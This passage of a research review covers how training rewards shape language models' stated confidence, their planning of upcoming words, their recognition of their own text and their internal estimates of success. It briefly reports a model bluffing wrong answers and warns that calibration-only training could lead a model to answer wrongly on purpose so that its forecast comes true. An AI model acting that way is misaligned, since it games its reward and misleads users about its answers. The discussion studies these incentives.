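Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth 0, so a model that maximises its score will always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The usual verifiable reward also favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

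"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. On the paper's account, the model need not have held a false belief about how much it knew, just as a student who bluffs in an exam may know that she is bluffing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" still scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one with a 95 per cent chance would expect to gain half a point. To score well,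 a model would have to use its chance of success to decide whether to answer, which is how a value estimate works. The proposal was meant for benchmarks, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) mentions later work that bases training rewards on the same idea.

### Paying for an honest number

One can also reward the confidence itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, give an answer, and then write down a number q between 0 and 1 as its confidence. With c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

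R = c − (q − c)²

The first term is the ordinary reward for correctness. The second is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the rewards are as follows.

| Confidence q | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
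| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The average reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

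Combined with the Brier term, the correctness term removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose. With the Brier term alone, an honest answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives none. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models trained only for calibration may exploit this. Such a model would forecast failure with perfect accuracy by making the outcome fit the prediction, as a thermostat does. Under the combined reward, the deliberately wrong answer earns 0 and the honest one earns 0.36 on average. Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. If the logarithm of the probability replaced the Brier term, the honest answer would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 earned by the deliberately wrong one.

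Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, which justified lower confidence in the model's answers. They then tested the model on held-out questions of the same type and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
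|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In a second experiment on mathematics problems, the combined reward lowered expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy fell only from 72.9 to 72.7 per cent.

The base model's ECE of 0.53 and GPT-4's 0.007 measure different things. OpenAI used the probabilities of the answer letters, while Damani and colleagues used a confidence number that the model wrote. In a base model, that number is a prediction of what a writer would put there, and pretraining involves no comparison between it and the model's own success.

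The model trained only for correctness was right 63 per cent of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. The two figures add up to 1, as they would if it had stated close to 100 per cent confidence every time. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Training the same base model with the same learning algorithm but a different reward produced a much better forecaster. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so the new prompt was not the main cause of the improvement.

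Reinforcement learning can therefore train an epistemic prediction. Once the model has written its answer, the confidence number it gives cannot change whether the answer is right, so the model can reduce the penalty only by changing the number. This resembles pretraining, where the model had to fit its predictions to text it could not change. The effect of reinforcement learning on a model's confidence depends on the form of the reward.

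Training a model to reach this optimum can still be difficult. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, and they get good results by separating the two objectives. This need not contradict the formula, which describes the best possible model and not how to train it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models often start with their stated confidence concentrated in a narrow range, so they rarely try other numbers that the reward could strengthen. It proposes supervised training on a wider spread of well-calibrated numbers before reinforcement learning begins.

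### A number written to earn a score

A sceptic can object that a model trained to state its confidence gives a particular number because such outputs scored well in training. On this view, "70 per cent" doesn't report the model's uncertainty, just as its flattery doesn't report admiration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* gives this objection some support. It describes a range of rewards, some favouring overconfidence and some underconfidence, and the models' confidence tended to shift in the direction the reward favoured.

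A human forecaster whose employer pays her by the Brier score also produces numbers to earn a score, but her forecasts are still about rain. If the sky clears, she earns most by lowering her forecast, and she can't make it rain. The sceptic is right that the number is only as honest as the scoring rule makes it, but it doesn't follow that the number is control-oriented. That depends on whether the forecast or the outcome changes when the two disagree.

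The objection still applies when the model doesn't write its confidence as a number. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) has the model answer each question several times, and rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. How often the answers agree then indicates the model's confidence, but reward has also trained the model to produce that level of agreement.

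A more serious worry is that the model's stated confidence may track something much cruder than its chance of being right. On the two-paragraph questions, a model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and wrote 62.1 per cent after every answer would have an ECE of zero and an average Brier penalty of about 0.24. The trained model's penalty was 0.21. Its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but the ECE of 0.03 makes it look better at this than it was. The model may partly have learned to write a lower number when the supporting paragraphs were missing, which is sensible but would not help on a test without paragraphs.

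The results on unfamiliar questions fit this worry. The ECE there was still 0.21, and when Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often totaled more than 1.

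## Predicting one's own next words: planning and self-recognition

A model's guess about what it will write next can affect what it writes, unlike a confidence number added to a finished answer. The guess could also differ from what the model then writes, so it is the kind of internal state that was missing from the evidence from preference training.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model considered rhymes before reaching the end of the second line, the researchers broke its internal activity down into features, patterns that each tend to accompany one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before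 the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" does not lead naturally to "habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some plans. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce it.

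If the examples are typical, the "rabbit" feature is a prediction that helps make itself true. At the line break, it makes the model more likely to write "like a", which suits a comparison with an animal. Once the model has written those words, "rabbit" becomes a more likely ending.

Pretraining could produce this mechanism even though the model cannot influence the pretraining text. Human poets often have a rhyme in mind before they finish a line, so a model that has guessed the last word will predict the middle of the line better. During pretraining, this guess is only a prediction about someone else's poem, but when the model generates text, the same guess shapes the line it writes.

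### Telling a plan from a clue

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call an internal state a plan only if it meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning). Being able to decode the later word from the network isn't enough. For example, a model that has reached "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next even if it didn't.

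The simplest plans Hanna and Ameisen studied cover two words. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the next noun is "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes the article. When the researchers switched these features off, the model became less likely to write "an". When they amplified the corresponding features fivefold in cases where a model had failed to predict "an", performance improved sharply. The smallest Qwen3 models always predicted the more common "a".

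Hanna and Ameisen also show that a probe can mislead by predicting a model's output from activity that does little to cause it. They had models continue a story by introducing an animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the network's activity at the end of the prompt. The probe did fairly well on some models. But when they replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

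The same gap appears in rhyming. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models they tested. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the new lines took on the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although replacing the activity at the last word of the first line often changed the rhyme. Those two models evidently keep drawing on the word they have to rhyme with and don't use the information at the line break.

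### Base models plan too

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-training creates plans by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on short programming problems. They counted a feature as a plan if it promoted a later word, and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word altogether.

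In one problem, the tuned model had to write a program that sorted a list of pairs by their second element. While the model was choosing a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would later specify which element to sort by. With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

Nainani and colleagues took 60 problems that the tuned model had solved and could classify its solutions to 24 of them, 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The tuned model's perfect record means little, because the researchers had chosen problems it got right. The base model's failures are more informative. In one case it planned toward "max" where the tuned model planned toward "sort", and so never put the digits in order. In another it had a right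 plan and a wrong plan at once, and suppressing the wrong one was enough to produce the correct formula. The base model could already plan, and tuning seems to have improved its choice of target.

The tuned Gemma-2-2B did not plan its rhyme for the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and tuned versions where both were available. For each pair of rhymes, they subtracted a model's average internal activity on first lines ending in one rhyme from its average on first lines ending in the other. They then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when they pushed it toward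 "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They also checked whether the models chose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Base models showed these effects too, though they were generally stronger in larger and tuned models. Since every measure of planning rose with the ability to rhyme, tuning may mainly have made the models more reliable at rhyming.

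Hanna and Ameisen are more doubtful about couplets. In their Qwen3 experiments, pushing the larger models toward a new rhyme worked about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before the rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words had. Their test compares two versions of a line, whereas Maar and colleagues compare a line with chance, so a weak effect could appear in only one of the tests. Both teams find that planning increases with model size.

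Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why reinforcement learning might increase planning. If a model fails to predict "an" during pretraining, the training text supplies it anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A model that learns from its own text has to continue from its mistakes, so its training may favor planning more strongly. This is plausible, but neither comparison of base and tuned models tests it, because an instruction-tuned model may have been through several kinds of post-training.

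### When the text goes against the plan

Suppressing a planned word shows that the plan influences the text, but not whether the model keeps its plan when the text conflicts with it. In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen report a test that comes close to settling this. They made the model use the wrong article or verb and looked at the word it wrote next.

After the right article, the larger models produced the expected noun more than 80 per cent of the time. After the wrong article, even the best models produced it only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so the planned noun sometimes overrode grammar but usually did not.

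The test with verbs gave a clearer result. After a sentence in which some animals leave a group, the model had to continue "Now there is" or "Now there are" with the number remaining. Small models gave the right number whichever verb they received, even if that meant writing "there are 1 dog". The two largest models normally chose the verb to match the number, but when they were given "is" incorrectly, they tended to change the number to "1" to match the verb.

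A reader who trusts the text would do the same, inferring from "there is" that the author must have had one animal in mind and revising the guess. The plan in these models therefore behaves more like an epistemic prediction about the sentence than like a thermostat's setting.

The test is hard for a controller to pass, though, because it counts only the next word. A model planning to write "accountant" could recover from a wrongly supplied "a" by writing "a certified accountant", but the test would count this as a failure. A better version would alter a line near its start, leave the model several words to recover, and record how often it still reached the planned ending.

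### How sure a model is of its own text

Post-training also changes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with RLHF predict arbitrary documents worse than their base models do. They suggest that RLHF models keep long answers coherent by concentrating probability on phrases that recur across many answers to the same prompt. These phrases act as an implicit blueprint, which makes it harder for the model to predict documents that don't contain them.

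The usual measure of spread is entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and about 0.69 nats if it is split evenly between two.

G. and Lindsey (2026) report in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-trained models have an entropy three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. A model has an entropy of 0.02 nats if it gives one token a probability of 99.7 per cent and one other token the rest. An entropy of 1.74 nats is roughly that of an even choice among six tokens.

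Those medians come from texts that differ in author, subject and format, so G. and Lindsey also ran a more controlled comparison. They had five tuned models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts, such as "How do airplanes stay in the sky?". They then ran each model on all the answers and recorded its entropy at every token. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the cause were one model writing more predictable prose, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

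They call this implicit recognition, meaning only that a model's output distribution differs between its own text and other text. The model need not report any difference. Llama's entropy also fell further when the text was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's turn or outside the chat format.

Given the same answers, the base version of Llama had about the same entropy on the tuned version's text as on the other models' text. This is a weak control, because the base model had not written any of the answers. Among tuned models, the advantage for a model's own text grew with size, from essentially zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

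### OLMo-3, stage by stage

OLMo-3 32B is especially useful here because its developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. The base model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. G. and Lindsey compared each checkpoint's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on answers from the five other models.

| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
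|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| After DPO | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| After verifiable rewards | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, with the most widening here |

Supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce the effect in the assistant's turn, and DPO extended it to the user's turn and to text without chat formatting. Both methods are off-policy, so the model had learned to treat its own text differently without training on its own current outputs. Reinforcement learning then modestly widened the gap.

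This rules out the idea that a model must experience the consequences of its own outputs before it can tell them from other text, the explanation that would best fit an account linking reinforcement learning to agency. Even the widening is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning in particular, because the last checkpoint also had more training in total, and the comparison includes no version given the same amount of further supervised fine-tuning or DPO instead.

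The lack of an effect in the base model is less certain than the table suggests. Every checkpoint's own answers were compared with the same set of polished answers from tuned assistants. A base model's own answers are likely to be less focused, which could raise its entropy enough to hide a small advantage. But the argument about reinforcement learning relies only on the effect already being present after supervised fine-tuning, not on the base model's result.

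G. and Lindsey suggest how training on other people's answers could affect the way a model handles its own. They propose that training on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident in those turns, so the tokens it then writes are less surprising to it, and that this unsurprising text lowers its entropy further. Unsurprising text already lowers entropy in base models.

### Surprise and what the model does with it

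The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given that token. G. and Lindsey first had the base version of Llama generate text at different temperatures. Lower temperatures make sampling favour likely tokens more strongly. The model's entropy fell as the text went on at low temperatures and rose at high ones. It stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities unchanged.

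They then measured the effect one token at a time. They held a context fixed, noted the entropy H of the model's prediction, appended one token that was more or less likely under that prediction, and measured the entropy again. The change ΔH roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + b

The average surprise of a token sampled from a distribution equals that distribution's entropy, so S − H is how much more surprising a token was than expected. The constant a measures how strongly the model reacts to that excess, and b is the change when the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

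Suppose H is 1 nat, a is 0.5 and b is 0. A token with a surprise of 1.4 nats raises the entropy by 20 per cent, and a token with a surprise of 1 nat leaves it unchanged. If b is −0.3 instead, the first token lowers the entropy by 10 per cent and the second by 30 per cent.

G. and Lindsey found that a was similar in the base model reading web text, the tuned model reading web text and the tuned model starting a chat answer. However, b was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative for the tuned model in chat. Both versions of Llama therefore become less certain after an unexpected token, but in chat the tuned model also becomes more certain by default.

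That extra drop might not depend on who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey measured it at the very start of an answer, where a model still has most of its choices to make and almost any first word rules out many of them. They did not run the base model in the chat format in this experiment, so the result doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of position.

G. and Lindsey got firmer evidence about surprise by intervening on the network. They averaged its internal activity separately over moments of high and low surprise, then pushed the network toward one average or the other. Pushing toward high surprise raised the entropy of its output, and pushing toward low surprise lowered it. They could also read the model's entropy off its internal activity, but pushing on that representation had almost no effect. In chat, pushing it over a range of 0.93 nats changed the output's entropy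 by 0.04 nats.

The surprise state registers a prediction error. G. and Lindsey observed that the model's predictions of what comes next then become less certain, which is how a forecaster should respond. A controller would instead try to bring the text back to the expected course.

### Settling on haggis

The same study looks at commitment to a topic as well as to a word. G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with one open prompt and one specific prompt. In one pair, the open prompt was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the specific one asked the model to describe haggis. They sampled 50 answers to each open prompt. In all eight domains, the tuned model's most common topic came up more often than the base model's did, and the tuned model named fewer different topics overall.

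G. and Lindsey describe this as commitment before the first token, but the samples alone don't establish that much. A network does the same computation each time it reads the same prompt, so all 50 answers start from the same internal state. If some answers are about one food and some about another, that state can't have fixed the choice, though it may have heavily favoured one food. The formula for the RLHF optimum leads us to expect the same narrowing.

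G. and Lindsey next interfered with the choice by prefilling the answer, which means writing its first few words and having the model continue from there. When they began an answer to the open food prompt with "Haggis is", the tuned model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same words followed the request to describe haggis. This happened in every domain. The pattern reversed in the base model, presumably because the prefilled words narrowed a choice that the prompt had left open.

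The tuned model thus detects that the answer has departed from its likely course. If its favourite topic were a set-point, we would also expect the model to return to it, perhaps by mentioning haggis briefly and then turning to the food it would otherwise have chosen. G. and Lindsey measured the model's uncertainty but did not report how often it changed the subject.

### Asking whether the words are its own

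A model can also report on prefilling when asked. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model answered the question, examined its answer, and judged whether it had been prefilled. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it assigned the correct verdict, "prefilled", a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

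To find out what the verdict depends on, G. and Lindsey edited the model's cache. As a language model processes text, it stores a set of numbers for each token in this cache and uses them when processing later tokens, instead of processing the earlier text again. G. and Lindsey replaced the numbers for the user's prompt, "Think of a food", with those for its paired prompt, "Describe haggis", so that the model would draw on the second prompt when processing later tokens.

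They did this in both directions:

- The model freely chose a topic and correctly reported no prefill. After the swap, it claimed that there had been one. This worked in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to make the swap.
- The model received a prefilled answer about haggis and correctly reported it. After the swap, the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the five domains, and to 0.16 in the fifth.

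The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to examine it. The model therefore seems to compare the question and answer only when producing the verdict. This comparison also doesn't use the surprise signal. When they applied only the part of the swap that overlapped with the representations of surprise and entropy, the verdict did not change, but the rest of the swap had the full effect.

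G. and Lindsey interpret the numbers stored in the cache as the model's intention, which the model compares with what it wrote. But those numbers also encode the question. If they indicate a request about haggis and the answer is about something else, the mismatch is good evidence of interference, even if the model never intended anything. The swap makes the question and answer disagree in the first case and agree in the second, which would produce both results.

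The success before any swap is harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". A stored preference for another topic may have revealed the prefill, but the wording may have done so too. In a similar example without a prefill, the model opened with "The concept I've chosen to explain is", and an answer that begins "Haggis is" lacks that introduction.

### From simulation to enaction?

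G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulation to what they call enaction. On the simulator view, a model predicts the assistant as it would any other character. An enacting model would embody the assistant, treating its internal states as determining what comes next and its outputs as actions that will become its own inputs. They argue that such a model would benefit from low entropy because random sampling would then be less likely to divert it.

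One plainer explanation is that a model's own text is, by construction, text to which it assigns high probability. Such text has low perplexity, a measure that rises with average surprise, and low surprise lowers entropy even in a base model. G. and Lindsey cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges rate low-perplexity text higher regardless of who wrote it. G. and Lindsey's grid of five models doesn't separate authorship from surprise. To do that, one could compare a model's own text with passages from other models that have the same perplexity for that model, and see whether any gap remains.

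Another explanation is that post-training sharpens distributions generally, especially on the kind of text it trains on. G. and Lindsey also cite Park and colleagues, who found that a common feature of reinforcement-learning algorithms lowers entropy even when the rewards are random. Random rewards give a model nothing to aim at, so lower entropy is not by itself a sign that the model has acquired an aim.

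General sharpening does not explain why each model has its lowest entropy on its own answers, or why OLMo-3 after supervised fine-tuning has lower entropy on its own text in the assistant's turn and higher entropy on it elsewhere. Tests with different characters also count against familiarity with the assistant's usual style as the only explanation. When G. and Lindsey instructed all five models to write as a pirate, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. Llama's entropy was lowest when it read a text as the same character that wrote it, and lowest of all when that character was the default assistant. G. and Lindsey conclude that likelihood and familiarity both contribute, which is a more modest claim than enaction and fits the evidence better.

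One result does suggest that Llama handles its own text in a distinct way, and not merely with more confidence. G. and Lindsey kept Llama and the chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with text from a much smaller Qwen model. Llama then represented surprise and entropy along almost entirely different internal directions. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the substitute text would also have been more surprising and perhaps worse.

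If a model does recognise its own text, it knows where the text came from, but that knowledge becomes part of control only if the model uses it to keep an answer on course. These experiments did not test for that. They also used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, and some used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that on-policy reinforcement learning could produce a different kind of recognition from the one they found. They did not test agents, whose own words alternate with files, search results and error messages that they did not write.

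## Reasoning models and their internal estimates of success

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they often abandon an approach and start again. Developers train them mainly with verifiable rewards. A model that goes back after a mistake seems to be compensating for a disturbance, as a controller would. These models are therefore a good place to look for an internal state that tracks how well the work is going and affects what the model does next.

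DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025, shows the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because DeepSeek applied it to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. A program rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and code that passed its tests. The model also earned reward for putting its reasoning between set markers, but the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

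For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and training compared each answer with the rest of its group. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If six of the eight were right, each right answer would score only 0.58. If all eight were right, or all wrong, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that problem.

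The average m is a rough estimate of the model's chance of solving the problem. InstructGPT's training used a separate network for such estimates, whereas DeepSeek's method counts the correct answers in a group. When someone asks the finished model a question, there is no group of answers to count, so any estimate of its own chances has to come from inside the network.

DeepSeek reported that accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent during training. The average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The model also checked its work and changed its approach more often. A model would behave this way if it had learned either to keep working until its answer looked right or that long, self-correcting texts tend to end in right answers.

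### New abilities or better odds

Training can raise accuracy by giving a model solutions it could not have produced before, or by making it produce more often the solutions it already found now and then. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tried to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

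Clay and colleagues recount that models trained with verifiable rewards did better than the base models when k was small, but the base models caught up as k grew. In many of Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models overtook them.

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10 per cent of its attempts and a harder problem on 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first on 95 per cent of attempts but never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 47.5 per cent and the base model's is 6 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the first. On this account, training concentrates probability on solutions the base model already had and loses a few others.

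Some successes at large k could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base model's rare successes and found at least one with sound reasoning for most of the problems they checked.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied with *ProRL*, also in 2025. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But the starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so the result is better evidence of what more reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model than of what it adds to a base model.

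Theory suggests how both findings could hold. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and each problem has one right answer of N tokens, with k choices for each token. If the base model gives the right answer a probability α, the number of scored answers that training needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than guessing, α is k⁻ᴺ, which is one in ten billion for ten tokens with ten choices each. In the worst case, training that rewards only finished answers cannot practically get past this "base model barrier".

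A reward for each correct step removes the barrier. A guesser who learns after every token whether it was right needs about ten tries per token, or a hundred for ten tokens. Clay and colleagues' experiment with partial credit for a film quotation fits this, and they also tested partial credit on a single AIME problem. The starting model solved the problem on 3.9 per cent of attempts. Training with a reward for only the right answer raised this to 10.2 per cent, while also rewarding five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 per cent. Some of the resulting solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

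Clay and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning only selects among existing abilities. The counterexample is weak because a model that succeeds on 3.9 per cent of attempts has a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so it already had the ability by Yue and colleagues' measure. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the right answer, its success rate stayed at zero under both rewards, although it learned to complete more of the intermediate steps.

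Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with a strong bias toward mathematics, improved on mathematics when it was trained with random rewards on only mathematical prompts. A version of OLMo 3 trained in a similar way fell from 86 per cent to about 32 per cent on a test of school mathematics. Clay and colleagues' explanation is that training on a narrow set of prompts made each model's most likely answers even more likely, and only Qwen's were mostly right. Accuracy can therefore rise even when the reward is unrelated to success, so a rise is poor evidence that a model has learned to steer toward success.

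If Yue and colleagues are right that the base model could already write the whole solution, including the checks and fresh starts, then reinforcement learning does not turn a predictor into a controller in the strong sense of building the controller's parts. It could still do so in a weaker sense, by connecting an existing estimate of success to an existing tendency to start again. An electrician similarly makes a thermostat by connecting a thermometer and a boiler that already work.

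Even if *ProRL* is right that training adds abilities, training still might not make a model a controller, because a new way of solving equations may be one more learned response. Control depends on what the model does when a solution goes wrong, which the dispute over which solutions it can reach does not address.

### Value and surprise

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward that the system can expect from there. For a model solving a problem with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

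V(sₜ) = E[ r | sₜ ]

where sₜ is the problem plus everything the model has written up to step t. This is the probability that the model will end with a right answer if it carries on from that point. Researchers can measure it by having the model continue many times from the same place. If two out of ten continuations succeed, the value is about 0.2.

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the change in value from one step to the next:

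δₜ = γ V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

At the last step, the actual reward replaces V(sₜ). The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but here it is close enough to 1 to ignore.

Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, leaving out the multiples of 5, and has an even chance of success at the start. It writes three paragraphs, with these invented values:

| Paragraph | Value afterwards | TD error |
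|---|---|---|
| Adds all the numbers and gets 5,050 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Adds the multiples of 5 and gets 950, which is wrong | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Checks the sum, gets 1,050 and answers 4,000 | 1 (right answer) | +0.8 |

The errors add up to 0.5, the difference between the final reward and the starting value. The value after the second paragraph is low because this model rarely catches such slips. The value would be close to 1 for a model that always caught them.

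A value estimate is a prediction about the model's own future work. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much the latest step changed that prediction, whereas a thermostat's error measures the distance from a target. The TD error can therefore be zero in a failing solution if the prediction stays low.

### Reading value from the network

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for both quantities inside language models. They did much of the work on Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, which is the open base model Qwen-2.5-7B further trained with verifiable rewards. Each layer of the model represents the text as a long list of numbers. Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron, though "unit" is less likely to mislead.

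Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer probe to estimate value from all the units in one layer of the model. Training pushed each estimate to match the next one, and the last estimate to match the actual reward. They then ranked the units by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe worked about as well with only 1 per cent of the units as with all of them. They call the remaining units value neurons.

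Xu and colleagues took the probe's reading before the model began writing its answer, and measured how well the reading separated problems the model went on to solve from those it failed. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Across four models and two benchmarks, AUC averaged 0.67 for the value neurons and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. Question length, which can be measured without looking inside the network, averaged 0.62.

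The early reading from the units is only modestly informative. On the smallest model, question length was a better predictor, even though Xu and colleagues used whichever share of units gave the best result. At that stage, the units may mostly reflect how hard a problem looks. At the end of an answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

To measure TD errors, they divided answers into paragraphs and estimated the value at each break from repeated continuations. They then trained a second probe to predict the change over each paragraph. This probe relied on units they named "dopamine neurons", after brain cells whose firing tracks unexpected rewards. In their examples, one such unit peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is looser, with a rank correlation between predicted and measured TD errors that averaged 0.28 across the layers of the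 7-billion-parameter model, even after they excluded all changes of 0.3 or less.

Xu and colleagues also used the second probe to guide a search. The model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, and a program kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy averaged 72.3 per cent across three models, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program picked at random. Together, the model and the program select text by its expected effect on success, which is a step toward control. But Xu and colleagues added the program that uses the estimate to choose text, and the network may not use the estimate that way on its own.

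### Removing the units

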